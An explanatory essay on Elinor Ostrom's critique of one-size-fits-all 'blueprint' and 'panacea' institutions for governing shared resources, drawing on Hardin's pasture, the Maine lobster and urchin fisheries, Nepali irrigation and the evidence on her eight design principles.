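# Ostrom's critique of blueprint thinking and institutional panaceas

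## What did Ostrom mean by a blueprint and a panacea?

Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) was an American political scientist who studied how people share fisheries, forests, pastures, irrigation canals and groundwater. In 2009 she became the first woman to win the Nobel Prize in economics. Early writing on environmental problems often treated the ruin of shared resources as inevitable. Anderies and Janssen (2012), in *Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012)*, credit her with challenging the assumption that communities could not solve these problems themselves. For two decades, she also warned against prescribing one standard set of rules for many different places.

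In Ostrom's usage, a *blueprint* is a standard institutional design that people apply in many places without fitting it to each. A *panacea* is a single type of governance, such as state, private or community ownership, that people recommend for every problem in a broad class. She criticised advocates of both for neglecting *fit*, the match between an institution and the resource, the users and the wider setting. An *institution*, in this literature, is a set of written or unwritten rules that people use to organise repeated dealings with one another, such as a national fisheries law or a village's customary limit on grazing.

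### Hardin's pasture and its two remedies

Ostrom was arguing against conclusions that others had drawn from a short article. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the American biologist Garrett Hardin asked readers to imagine a pasture "open to all". A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it but shares the damage from overgrazing with the other herders, so every herder keeps adding animals until the grass runs out. Hardin meant the pasture as a metaphor for overpopulation. Other writers applied it to acid rain, urban crime and the spending habits of the US Congress.

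In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) restated the story as a game between two herders. If each grazes half the animals the meadow can feed, each earns 10 units of profit. If both graze as many animals as they can sell, each earns nothing. If only one holds back, that herder loses 1 unit and the other earns 11. Overgrazing earns a herder more whatever the neighbour does (11 against 10, or 0 against −1), so two sensible herders both overgraze and earn nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who cannot make a deal with each other.

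Policy writers drew two remedies from the pasture example. One was state control, in which a government agency decides who may graze and how many animals they may bring, and punishes anyone who exceeds the limit. In the two-herder game, a fine of 2 units is enough to deter overgrazing if the agency never makes a mistake, because overgrazing beside a restrained neighbour then yields 9, less than the 10 that restraint yields. The other remedy was private ownership. If each herder owns half the meadow, a herder who overstocks ruins only that half. In 1978, Hardin saw no alternatives to the tragedy except "a private enterprise system" and "socialism".

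The pasture is a *common-pool resource*, meaning that it is costly to exclude users and that each user's take leaves less for the others. Fish stocks and groundwater basins are also common-pool resources. A weather forecast is not, because one person's use takes nothing away from anybody else, even though it may be hard to keep people from using it. The pasture is also under *open access*, meaning that no rules limit who may use it or how much they take. Open access depends on the rules, so it can end without any change in the pasture itself.

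Hardin described open access. Nobody in his story keeps strangers out, counts the animals or talks to the neighbours. Ostrom (2007) pointed out in *A diagnostic approach for going beyond panaceas* that the story assumes no governance system exists. Many pastures and forests that villages held in common did have rules, so the story did not describe them, and a remedy designed for open access could do harm there. By Ostrom's account, governments that nationalised village forests in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India turned limited-access resources into open-access ones.

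### How a metaphor turned into a policy

Ostrom thought the models were very useful for explaining how rational people can produce results that none of them wants. But in the first chapter of *Governing the Commons*, she wrote that they were dangerous when used "metaphorically as the foundation for policy".

The slide from model to policy tends to start when an observer notices that a real fishery resembles the pasture in one or two respects, such as having many users and a single stock. The observer labels the fishery a "tragedy of the commons" and then assumes that the rest of the model applies too, including the assumption that users cannot change the rules they live under. That assumption is reasonable for the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, who are in jail, but herders and fishers can often meet, argue and agree on something. Ostrom's example is a 1980 speech in which Canada's fisheries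 minister, Roméo LeBlanc, warned of the ruin that follows from "everybody fishing as he wants". He implied that Canadian fisheries in general worked that way, which Ostrom called empirically incorrect.

Analysts who assume that resource users are helpless must look elsewhere for a solution. Ostrom collected examples of how confidently two camps had prescribed one. In 1973, William Ophuls saw no solution except "the tragic necessity of Leviathan", meaning a state with overwhelming coercive power. In 1981, Robert J. Smith called private property rights "the only way to avoid the tragedy of the commons" in natural resources and wildlife. Although their prescriptions were very different, both camps assumed that an outside authority must impose the new institution on the people who use the resource.

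Ostrom replied that both positions are "too sweeping in their claims", and that "many solutions exist to cope with many different problems". In her view, getting institutions right is slow and full of conflict. It requires reliable information about a particular time and place, and rules that the people there will accept.

Two rival "only ways" cannot both be right, but one of them could be. A single counterexample is enough to refute the word "only", and Ostrom's book supplies several, among them a Turkish inshore fishery whose users devised and policed their own rota of fishing spots. Refuting the more modest view that state control, or private ownership, works best in *most* cases would take comparative evidence, not just a handful of counterexamples.

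In the same chapter, Ostrom offers her own alternative, also as a game. The herders negotiate before they put any animals on the meadow, and they pay an outside party to enforce whatever they agree. Either herder can veto a proposal, so the only deal both will accept splits the grazing and the enforcement cost equally. Each then earns 10 minus their share of that cost, so the deal is worth making as long as the share is below 10. If the talks fail, the herders are back in Hardin's game, no worse off than before.

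Ostrom called this arrangement "merely one way", and then "no panacea". The herders may misjudge how many animals the meadow can feed, their monitoring may break down, or the enforcer may fail to do what it promised. She was applying the same scepticism to self-government that she had just applied to the state and the market.

### From Korten's learning process to the "panacea problem"

Ostrom took the word "blueprint" from writing on development aid. David Korten, in *Community Organization and Rural Development* (1980), used five Asian case studies to argue that aid programmes should be a learning process rather than follow the usual practice of carrying out a design that a bureaucracy had laid down in advance. Under the blueprint approach, planners choose a design based on pilot projects and administrators carry it out as written. Under a learning process, staff and villagers first find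 out what works in one place, then how to do it at a reasonable cost, and only then expand the programme, correcting errors as they appear. A planner with a blueprint has to know enough before the programme starts, but Korten expected most of the useful knowledge to come afterwards.

In *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, Ostrom (2005) adopted Korten's term and defined blueprint thinking as taking a remedy that has succeeded in one or more places and prescribing it for a wide variety of problems "clustered under a single name". Scholars and citizens can fall into it as easily as policymakers and donors. She listed both blueprint thinking and easily available outside funding among five threats to communities that govern their own resources. The two are linked because people who want a grant design projects to please the funder and have an incentive to say that existing local arrangements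 have failed.

The formula that people copy can be a whole constitution, a single voting rule, or just the way a project starts. It can also be another country's programme, as when Argentina imitated a Mexican anti-poverty scheme. Ostrom included some of her natural allies in this criticism, writing that advocates of community governance had "tragically" sometimes fallen into the trap as well. Her example was the World Bank's Community Driven Development programme, whose standard formula was to require that local officials or communities make the initial proposal for a project. Annual spending on such projects rose from $325 million in 1996 to more than $2 billion in 2003. She judged that enthusiasm drove that growth more than objective evaluation did. One review found new school buildings with few books in them and little effect on what the children learned.

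Two years later, she and two colleagues formally defined a panacea in *Going beyond panaceas* (Ostrom, Janssen and Anderies, 2007), the introduction to a set of articles in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They define it as "a blueprint for a single type of governance system" that "is applied to all environmental problems". Their examples are "government ownership, privatization, community property", so the definition covers community property as much as the other two.

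Ostrom and colleagues argue that people fall into "panacea traps" because of two false beliefs. The first is that a few simple models can represent every problem of resource governance. This belief rests on the second, that most resource users have the same preferences and see the world in the same way. If that were true, one model of a herder would apply to all herders, and one remedy would follow from it.

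Taken literally, the 2007 definition of a panacea applies to few people, since hardly anyone recommends a single form of ownership for *all* environmental problems. The 2005 account of blueprint thinking is looser and covers much more, because a "wide variety of problems" under one name could be every irrigation scheme in a country. Most of Ostrom's examples fit the looser account.

According to ASU News' *Articles detail why conservation efforts often fail*, from 2007, Ostrom compared standard conservation policies to doctors' former practice of prescribing two aspirin for every illness. The medical comparison was deliberate, since she wanted to replace panaceas with a *diagnostic approach*, in which the analyst identifies which features of a case matter before proposing rules for it. Each case is a *social-ecological system*, which means people, their rules and the natural resource they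 use, studied as one system.

In *Moving beyond panaceas*, Ostrom and Cox (2010) called the habit of recommending overly simplified institutions the "panacea problem". The problem has two dimensions. One is the blueprint approach, which offers the same remedy as "the" solution to every problem of a certain kind. Ostrom and Cox cite the sociologist Peter Evans, who in 2004 called a version of this "institutional monocropping", in which reformers impose on very different countries a design taken from an idealised picture of British and American institutions.

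The other dimension is how vague the remedy is. "Private ownership" of a fishery could mean a right to use a certain kind of net, to fish at a certain place and time, or to land a certain quantity. Under any of these, the fish stock would probably still belong to everyone in common. Ostrom complained in 1990 that advocates of both private ownership and central regulation were proposing almost "institution-free" institutions. Someone who only demands central regulation hasn't explained how an agency will get its information or who will check its inspectors. The two faults can occur separately. A ministry that enforces a 300-page manual in every district has a detailed blueprint, while an adviser who says "privatise this lake" has made a vague prescription for a single lake.

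### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Readers can easily attribute three different claims to Ostrom: that no design suits every case, that outsiders should not impose designs, and that local users govern best. A national agency that studied every lake and wrote separate rules for each would be imposing designs, but not a blueprint. If a village copied its neighbour's rules word for word, it would be using a blueprint that no outsider had imposed. The first and third claims conflict if the third is a universal rule, because a policy of handing every resource to its users is a panacea by the 2007 definition.

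Ostrom held that no design suits every case. She argued in *Understanding Institutional Diversity* that rules can be combined in too many ways for anyone to work out the best one, and that the setting keeps changing, so every change of rules is an experiment. But she found that long-lasting institutions had some general features in common, eight of which she called *design principles*. She confined her 1990 book to renewable resources within one country, with between 50 and 15,000 people affected, where users could seriously harm one another but not outsiders. She chose cases that showed the process clearly and said that they were "in no sense" a random sample.

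Her view of outsiders was more qualified. She objected to the presumption that change *must* come from outside and to outsiders who treat local knowledge as irrelevant, and she thought officials were dangerous when they "presume that they have the right design". But the contract game depends on an outside enforcer, and Ostrom accepted that some groups may need external help, for example where powerful members profit from the existing arrangement and block reform. She counted the absence of large supporting institutions among the threats to local governance. Her example of a good supporting institution was the US Geological Survey, which maps a groundwater basin at the users' request, pays part of the cost, and has no project of its own to promote.

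Ostrom thought that local users tend to govern best only under favourable conditions. She recognised the advantages of local control: people who have fished a bay for decades know how it behaves and whom they can trust, and they tend to write rules that are easy to monitor because they will be doing the monitoring. But she listed even more limits. Some users never organise. Others choose rules that fail, or live under a local elite that changes the rules only to its own advantage. A group may exclude people for reasons unrelated to whether they can be trusted, and without access to outside courts a quarrel over territory can turn into years of raids.

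Ostrom herself preferred *polycentric governance*, in which several partly independent centres of decision, at different scales, have overlapping powers. Larger governments can then protect people from local tyrants, share scientific information, and step in when a small system fails. She thought local control was plainly not enough for some resources. Fishing fleets now strip one coast of a valuable species and move on to the next, often faster than any local institution can respond, so Ostrom endorsed the call for institutions at every level from the local to the international.

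## Why should a standard design fail, and do the cases bear this out?

Ostrom had two main reasons to expect trouble from a standard design. First, a rule's effect depends on local conditions, so a rule that saves one fishery may do nothing for the next. Second, nobody can work out all these effects in advance, so a planner who applies one design everywhere is running a single very large experiment. Field cases give good support to the claim that local conditions matter, but weaker support to the claim, often made alongside it, that resource users outperform government agencies.

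### Changing one assumption in Hardin's story

In her 2007 article, Ostrom took Hardin's pasture apart to see what the ruin of the grass depends on. She found five assumptions:

- The resource is a pasture.
- No governance system exists.
- The animals move about, but each has an identifiable owner who can sell it for cash once it is fat.
- There are enough herders, given the size of the pasture, to damage its long-term productivity.
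- Each herder decides independently and goes for the largest short-term return.

Where all five hold, Ostrom expected Hardin to be right. The interesting cases are those in which one of them fails.

In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, Ostrom (1999) described laboratory experiments at Indiana University that varied the last assumption. Eight players took part in 20 to 30 rounds. In each round, every player received 10 tokens (25 in another version) and split them between a safe investment, which paid 5 cents a token, and a shared pool. If the group put X tokens into the pool, each of those tokens earned 23 − X/4 cents.

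The group earned most when X was 36, which made a pool token worth 14 cents. But any player could then gain by moving one more token from the safe investment to the pool, because the fall in the pool's return hurt mainly the other seven. Game theory predicts that self-interested players will keep doing this until X reaches 64 and a pool token is worth only 7 cents. In the 10-token version, each player then earns 66 cents a round instead of 91.

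Players who could not talk to one another did about as badly as predicted, or worse. With 10 tokens, they captured 37% of the possible gain over the safe investment. With 25 tokens, they ended up slightly worse off than if they had invested nothing in the pool (−3%).

After ten rounds, the experimenters let the players sit facing one another and talk before each further round. Choices stayed private and nobody could enforce a promise, so standard theory predicts that talking will make no difference. But groups with 10 tokens came close to 100% of the possible gain, and groups with 25 tokens averaged 62%. Players broke their agreements 5% of the time in the 10-token version and 13% of the time in the 25-token version, where cheating was more tempting.

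A further set of experiments, all with 25 tokens, shows even more clearly how one rule can depend on another. Players could pay a small fee to fine somebody else. Without discussion, this raised their gains to 39% of the maximum, but the fees and fines cancelled the improvement. When players could talk once before fining began, they reached 85%, or 69% after subtracting fees and fines. The power to fine was therefore valuable only to players who had first reached an agreement.

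The researchers also let six experienced groups decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. The four groups that adopted an agreement reached 93% of the maximum, while the two that did not reached 56%. But six groups is a tiny sample, and the four that agreed may have been more cooperative to begin with. All the players were also in one room and knew the payoffs exactly. The experiments refute the idea that unenforced promises never matter, but they do not show whether promises would restrain 3,000 boats.

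### Lobsters, urchins and cod

Ostrom's main field example was the Maine lobster fishery. In the 1870s, the state banned taking egg-bearing females. Many fishers scrubbed the eggs off and sold the lobsters anyway, which left little evidence of the offence.

The state later set up a fund to buy females of breeding age from the owners of lobster pounds, the enclosures where dealers keep live lobsters. A warden punched a hole in each one's tail, and anyone caught selling a lobster with a hole could be prosecuted. In 1948, the state changed the mark to a V-shaped notch, which lasts for two or possibly three moults. Soon afterwards, fishers began notching the egg-bearing females they caught, although no law required it. They also stopped selling females that others had notched.

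The notch gave lasting proof that a lobster was a breeding female, since a fisher could scrub off eggs but not a notch. According to Ostrom, notching worked only because of other facts about lobsters and the people who catch them. Fishers can return a trapped lobster to the sea unharmed, and it may go on breeding for decades. Most lobsters also stay fairly close to home, so the fishers of a harbour get much of the benefit of sparing its breeding females. If lobsters died in the trap, or if most of them migrated to distant harbours, fishers would give up part of their catch for little or no benefit.

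The social facts mattered as much. A newcomer must gain acceptance from a "harbor gang", the group that fishes from one harbour and defends a territory averaging about 100 square miles. If somebody puts a trap in the wrong place, members may tie a rope on it as a warning. If the owner ignores the warning, they destroy the trap.

The state and local custom both contributed to this result. The state invented the notch and set minimum and maximum sizes for lobsters. When stocks were very low in the late 1920s, it threatened to close the fishery, which helped local people enforce the rules. The gangs kept down the number of fishers, which the state did not try to do until 1995. Ostrom reported in 1999 that Maine needed only about six patrol officers on the water for 6,800 lobster fishers and all its other fisheries. The 1995 law gave local zones formal powers, and fishers in any of seven zones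 can now change several of their zone's rules by a two-thirds vote.

The dates make it hard to say how much the notch itself achieved. Stocks had already rebounded by the late 1930s, a decade before the 1948 law. *The cost of useful knowledge and collective action in three fisheries* (Wilson, Acheson and Johnson, 2013) reports that catches then averaged about 20 million pounds a year from 1947 to 1989 and climbed only after that, to a record 123 million pounds in 2012. Wilson and colleagues credit the rules, but also favourable water temperatures and a shortage of the large fish that eat lobsters.

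State figures show that landings have since fallen from a peak of about 132 million pounds in 2016 to about 86 million in 2024, still more than four times the 1947–1989 average. Fishers interviewed for *The Past, Present and Future of Conservation in the Maine Lobster Fishery* still thought notching important but said that it had declined too, apparently because abundant lobsters made it less worthwhile.

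Maine's green sea urchin fishery fared much worse. Demand from Japan set off a rush in 1987, and by 1993 urchins were the state's second most valuable catch after lobster. By 1994, nearly 3,000 licensed divers and small boats were harvesting them. The stock collapsed and was still depleted in 2013. Ostrom blamed the collapse on harvesters who were not local, had no shared norms about how much to take, and sold for export before officials took much notice.

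Ostrom compared Hardin's herders to "roving bandits", a term that the ecologist Fikret Berkes and colleagues had applied to fishing fleets that move from coast to coast. With coastal waters in place of the pasture, Hardin's other assumptions fit these fleets well, and so does his prediction. His model works where its assumptions hold, so someone has to check whether they hold in a given place.

Wilson and colleagues complicate her account of the urchins. They point out that the communities that conserved lobsters also wiped out local populations of urchins and of groundfish such as cod and haddock, and that many urchin harvesters also fished for lobsters. If so, the character of the community cannot be the whole explanation.

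Their own explanation is based on what a fisher needs to know. A lobster fisher can watch how neighbours move their traps and trade information with them for years, and so benefits from staying on good terms. A diver who leaves a good urchin site may come back a day later to find that someone has stripped it. Sharing the location would make that more likely, so urchin harvesters mostly searched alone and built few of the relationships that might have supported a rule.

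Maine licensed urchin harvesters from 1992 and later limited seasons and sizes. But it divided the whole coast into just two zones, while urchins live in patches of 100 to several thousand square metres. Within a zone, each patch was open to whichever licence holder got there first. Once harvesters had cleared a patch, kelp grew back and sheltered crabs that eat young urchins, so the urchins did not recover.

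The groundfish rules had a similar fault. From 1977, managers treated each species as one stock across the whole Gulf of Maine, but more recent evidence points to several local populations. A catch limit that is right on average does not stop boats from fishing out these populations one after another. This is close to what Ostrom's argument predicts for a standard design, although Wilson and colleagues also blame a political fight in which each group of fishers pushed for rules that suited it.

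Comparing the three fisheries is a better test than comparing Maine with a distant fleet, because the people in the three fisheries are roughly the same while the resource differs. The test is still weak, because there are only three cases and the researchers already knew how each had turned out when they explained it.

### Why every policy is an experiment

Ostrom argued in 1999 that studying each kind of place thoroughly before writing its rules would not remove the risk of failure, partly because there are too many possible combinations of rules to analyse. She divided any situation into seven components, including who takes part, what they may do, what they know and what they stand to gain or lose. If there are just five possible rule changes for each component, there are 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations (her paper misprints this as 75,525). Real lists are longer. Her team found at least 25 kinds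 of rule about who may use a resource and more than 100 about what users may do. The results also depend on local biology and on how people already get along. She therefore regarded every change of rules as an experiment with a real chance of failing.

The count of 78,125 combinations is weaker evidence against a standard design than it seems. A planner needs only a combination that is good enough, not the best one, and many may work about equally well. A village also has to choose among as many combinations as a ministry does.

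Ostrom's better argument is about learning. Farmers and fishers often see quickly what a new rule has done to their own harvest, and many groups can try different rules at the same time. A single authority tends to change the rules for every fishery under it at once, so one false assumption can cause a disaster across the whole region. The authority can run pilots first, but Ostrom thought that pilots are usually meant to find one set of rules for the entire jurisdiction.

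In a conference draft of the same paper, Ostrom (1998) gave an example in which any new policy for a coast has a 1 in 10 chance of failing. If one agency runs the whole coast, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the whole coast fails. If three independent authorities each run a third of it, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. The table adds a case with five authorities and the chance that at least one part of the coast fails.

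| Who sets the rules | Chance that the whole coast fails | Chance that at least one part fails |
|---|---|---|
| One authority | 10% | 10% |
| Three independent authorities | 0.1% | 27% |
| Five independent authorities | 0.001% | 41% |

On average, a tenth of the coast fails in every row, so splitting up authority does not reduce the expected amount of failure. It makes a total collapse much less likely and a partial one more likely. This is better for separate fisheries, because the places that succeed survive and the others can learn from them. But a single authority is safer where any one failure ruins everybody. If five villages on a flood plain each maintain their own stretch of one sea wall, for example, the right-hand column gives the chance that they all drown.

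The example also assumes that small authorities are no more likely to fail than a large one, which may be false if the large one has better scientists. And it assumes that their failures are independent. Ostrom wanted local groups to copy what worked for their neighbours, but the more they copy, the more likely they are to make the same mistake.

Designing a policy to withstand some mistakes can make it more vulnerable to others. In 2007, Marty Anderies and three colleagues applied robust control, an engineering method for designing systems that still work when some of the designer's assumptions are wrong, to a standard mathematical model of a fishery. They found that harvesting policies that were more robust to errors about the biology of the fish were less robust to errors about the economics. Maine may face a similar trade-off. Ostrom noted that changes elsewhere in the ecosystem had left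 the coast so dominated by lobsters that an epidemic could cause a sudden collapse, and that the lobster rules alone could not deal with that danger.

### Farmers, engineers and canals

The largest comparison comes from irrigation in Nepal. *Crafting analytical tools to study institutional change* (Ostrom and Basurto, 2011) draws on a database of more than 200 irrigation systems in 29 of the country's 75 districts. On average, farmer-managed systems performed better than those managed by government agencies. More of them were in good or excellent physical condition, and more achieved high technical and economic efficiency.

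Ostrom also cited Wai Fung Lam's study of over 100 irrigation systems in Nepal. Farmers who had built crude works from mud, rock, timber and sticks got higher yields and cropped their land more intensively than farmers on agency systems with modern headworks of concrete and iron.

One likely reason is who does the monitoring. On many of the farmers' systems, the guards are farmers who take turns, helped write the rules and will lose water if others cheat. Guards on government systems normally earn a monthly wage that does not depend on how well the canal works or whether the farmers are satisfied.

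But nobody assigned these canals to farmers or agencies at random. Agency systems tend to be larger, and larger canals are harder to run. Agencies may also have taken on the difficult sites. Ostrom reported that the farmers' advantage remained after controlling for physical terrain, which deals with part of this problem but does not account for history. Villages whose members already worked well together were probably more likely to build a canal, and farmers' systems that collapsed long ago are missing from the comparison, which raises the farmers' average.

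A smaller comparison across several countries is less clear. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), reported high performance in 18 of 25 farmer-managed irrigation systems (72%) but in only "40 percent" of 12 government-managed ones. It also gave the number of high performers among the government-managed systems as 7, which would be 58%. With so few systems, chance could explain the gap whichever figure is right.

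The case of Bali, in Indonesia, avoids some of these problems because the same fields can be compared before and after a change. Balinese farmers had long timed their planting and watering through a religious system that priests enforced and that agricultural experts and officials dismissed as superstition. When the government demanded more rice, experts recommended new varieties and three crops a year. Ostrom and Basurto report that disastrous pest outbreaks followed once some farmers abandoned the old schedule. Besides sharing out the water, the schedule had kept pests from spreading, and the experts had to reverse their advice.

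Bali is a case of a standard design failing. The Nepalese data mostly concern who should run a canal, which is a separate question because an agency could in principle write different rules for every canal, and farmers could all copy the same ones. Ostrom's work on the rules themselves is more direct evidence. After coding many fisheries and irrigation systems, she reported that no particular rule had a statistically positive relationship with performance, and that relying on a single type of rule for a whole set of resources was associated with worse results. These are correlations, and she gave no figures for their size, but they are what one would expect if it matters how well rules fit the resource.

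The same data also limit her argument. Systems with no rule about who could use the resource, or none about what users could do, consistently performed poorly. Having some rule of each kind therefore seems to have mattered nearly everywhere, even though no particular rule worked everywhere. Monitoring may be another general need. Ostrom cited a study of 279 village forest councils in the Kumaon region of India, in which the number of months a guard had worked mattered more to the state of the forest than any other factor. A lack of guards also helps to explain why nationalised village forests became open-access. Governments had cancelled the villagers' own rules but lacked the money or staff to guard the forests themselves.

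## Did Ostrom's own alternatives become blueprints?

Ostrom offered two main alternatives to blueprints: the eight design principles of 1990 and a diagnostic framework published in 2007. She intended both as aids to thinking about a particular case. But planners have sometimes treated the principles as a standard design, and governments and donors have promoted standard forms of community control.

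### From specific rules to general principles

Ostrom developed the design principles because she could not find any particular rule that went with success. In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009), she recalled spending weeks in the late 1980s rereading cases of long-lasting and failed institutions, redoing the statistics and "thinking that I was a dope". She then gave up on specific rules and looked for more general features, which many different rules could produce. She compared the long-lasting cases with the failures, because a feature that both shared could not explain why some lasted and others failed.

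She arrived at eight principles:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what users take out is in proportion to what they put in.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check on the resource and its users, and are either users themselves or accountable to them.
5. Penalties are graduated, so that they depend on how serious the offence is and on its circumstances.
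6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply near home.
7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, small organisations sit within larger ones.

Ostrom saw an example of graduated sanctions in the hills of Nepal in the 1990s. A cow was grazing in a pen in the middle of a village, and her Nepali colleagues explained that the pen was a kind of "cow jail". If a farmer broke the rules on water or canal maintenance and ignored a verbal warning, three adult members of the irrigation system could agree to put one of the farmer's cows there. The village council shared out the milk, and all the neighbours knew whose cow it was. The farmer could get the cow back by paying a modest fee.

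Such light penalties puzzled Ostrom at first. She had studied city policing for 15 years, and according to the economics of crime, the expected penalty must exceed the gain from the offence. In many villages, the first penalty is far smaller than that gain. She concluded that it works mainly by informing people. The offender learns that somebody noticed, and everyone else learns that somebody is checking, so they can keep obeying the rules without feeling like suckers.

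Other communities follow the same principle with quite different rules. In one Guatemalan community, offenders do extra work in the tree nursery or, for more serious offences, lose some of their access to firewood. Nobody could deduce these penalties, or the cow jail, from the principle alone.

### What the tests found

By 2008, Michael Cox, a graduate student at Indiana, had coded 33 studies by other researchers that evaluated Ostrom's design principles. Ostrom reported that 24 were moderately or highly supportive, 4 were neutral and 5 were negative, only one of them strongly. The published review, *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010), covers 91 studies. Their average rating was 3.73 on a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). Nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, which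 suggests that much of the criticism came from argument rather than fieldwork.

The review also codes 77 individual cases. For each one, the coders recorded which principles were present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. They split three of the principles in two, which gave 11 conditions. The table shows how often communities succeeded with and without each condition, leaving out cases with too little information.

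| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 (79%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| Clear where the resource ends | 22 of 31 (71%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 (80%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 (92%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 (74%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |
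| Monitors are present | 32 of 42 (76%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| Monitors are users or accountable to them | 27 of 28 (96%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 (65%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Quick, cheap settlement of disputes | 26 of 34 (76%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Right to organise | 28 of 41 (68%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Nested organisations | 27 of 40 (68%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |

Each condition was associated with more frequent success, but none guaranteed it and most were not necessary. For example, six communities succeeded even though most users could not help change the rules.

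It is harder to say whether the principles cause success. Researchers do not choose their cases at random, and villagers who already trust one another may find it easier both to hold meetings and to protect their forest. Causation can also run in reverse. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 community forests in India in which forests with guards were in worse condition. The study attributed this to villagers hiring guards when their forest is in trouble.

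Knowing the outcome can also affect the coding. A researcher who has watched a forest disappear may infer that its rules did not suit local conditions, which would make the 0 of 5 in the table weaker evidence than it appears. The reviewers also worked at Ostrom's own university. They tried to limit bias by following each author's conclusions rather than their own. When two coders disagreed about how supportive a study was, they used the lower score.

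Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases with a stricter definition of success. The resource had to be in lasting good condition, and its users had to have no problems with conflict or trust. The 39 successful cases met an average of 8.7 of the 11 conditions, while the 30 failures met 4.3. Among cases with fewer than six conditions, 30% of irrigation systems, 20% of forests and none of the fisheries succeeded. With more than nine, the success rates were 86%, 83% and 100%.

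Baggio and colleagues argue that we learn very little from a single principle and that success requires clusters of them. Which ones matter most depends on the resource. Clear membership is important for highly mobile resources such as tuna, while monitoring matters more for resources that stay put, such as forests. But rules that suit local conditions, and benefits in proportion to contributions, were important for all three kinds of resource. If this is right, a planner who treats the principles as a checklist of equally important items is misusing them.

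This test used the same cases, so it was not independent. Only 27 of the 69 had complete information, so the researchers repeated their analysis twice, treating every gap first as an absent principle and then as a present one. They also found enough disagreement with the original coding to call for better coding guidelines. Together, the reviews give good evidence that the principles tend to accompany success, but not that an outsider can produce success by introducing them.

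### How principles turn into templates

A project can satisfy the wording of a principle and still fail. *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas, 2009) describes a forestry cooperative that donors started in Peru's Palcazú valley and that later collapsed. Its member groups did not match the historical communities, and its hierarchical, profit-seeking rules clashed with local customs of giving and returning gifts. Morrow and Hull, who studied the cooperative, pointed out that many donor projects had clear boundaries on paper, but users could not keep outsiders from crossing them. They proposed that the boundary principle also require users to be able to defend the resource, and Ostrom agreed.

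She gave another example from Guatemala, where maps and tourist brochures clearly show the boundaries of the Maya Biosphere Reserve. But in a survey of one farming community in the reserve's buffer zone, almost 80% of the farmers knew nothing about the reserve or its boundaries. Both examples show that a formal boundary may mean little, though neither shows that planners were following Ostrom's list.

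The connection with Ostrom's work is closer in irrigation. Bruns (2009), in *Metaphors and Methods for Institutional Synthesis*, credits research in her tradition with encouraging governments to hand canals over to farmers through "irrigation management transfer" programmes. Bruns adds that people sometimes applied the design principles in crude, "blueprint" ways. These programmes usually set up water user associations, which officials judged by their charters, formal posts and written reports.

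Forming an association is much easier than improving the water supply. According to Bruns, many associations soon faded away or lasted only while they helped attract project money. Transfer led to substantial changes in Colombia, Mexico and Turkey, especially where farming was relatively commercial. But it achieved less than intended in Indonesia, the Philippines and the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where many smallholders grow irrigated rice.

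A standard association would also be a poor fit for some irrigation that already works. In northeast Thailand, farmers build earth weirs across streams before the rainy season and rebuild them after floods. Otherwise they often do little together, because there are few canals to clean and they rarely need to share out water. The water spreads from field to field, so nobody can say exactly who benefits, and some villagers help even though the weir does not serve their land. This arrangement does poorly on the principles of clear boundaries and proportional benefits, but it suits streams whose flow varies widely. Bruns warns that moving an institution closer to the principles will not always improve it.

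In 2007, Ruth Meinzen-Dick saw user groups as one in a series of irrigation panaceas, after government agencies and before water markets. Reformers promoted each one because it had succeeded in a few places, but none worked consistently elsewhere. Community control of forests and wildlife has a similarly mixed record. *Reflecting on the next generation of models for community-based natural resources management*, a 2010 editorial in *Environmental Conservation*, describes it as a widespread approach of the previous three decades, with many successes and about as many apparent failures.

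### Principles as questions

Ostrom saw the danger that planners would build a "one-size-fits-all project" out of her principles. She also doubted that any list could be both necessary and sufficient for success. Her solution was to turn the principles into questions that local users and officials could ask about their own system. Three of them, in simpler words, are:

- How can we make it clearer who may use this resource, and where?
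- Who is monitoring the system, and do they have good reasons to do it well?
- Can we adjust the penalties so that a small first offence brings a warning?

This is an improvement, because people can answer a question in ways the planner did not expect. But some of the questions still contain the old advice. The one about monitoring is open, but the one about boundaries assumes that clearer boundaries would be better. Neighbouring groups of herders in the Sahel jointly manage zones where their territories overlap, and negotiate access to other land when they need it. A project that pressed them to draw sharper lines could cut them off from pasture in a drought.

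Ostrom replied that boundaries can move or overlap without being unclear. Among these herders, each group has priority on its home territory, and others may use the land seasonally or occasionally. This fairly answers critics who want looser boundaries but not open access. It also means a planner has to learn a good deal about the herders before the question about boundaries is useful.

### The diagnostic framework

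Ostrom's 2007 framework covers more of the surrounding context, sorting the features of a social-ecological system into eight broad categories. Four of them describe the resource system (such as a fishery), the resource units (the fish), the users and the governance system. Together these shape the next two categories, interactions (such as harvesting and quarrels) and outcomes. The last two cover related ecosystems and the social, economic and political setting.

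Each category has a second tier of more specific variables, 51 in all. Those for users include their number, their leadership and how much they depend on the resource. Some of these variables have a third tier. For example, "distinctive markings" on resource units may be natural or artificial, and the artificial ones include cattle brands and the notches that Maine's fishers cut in lobsters' tails.

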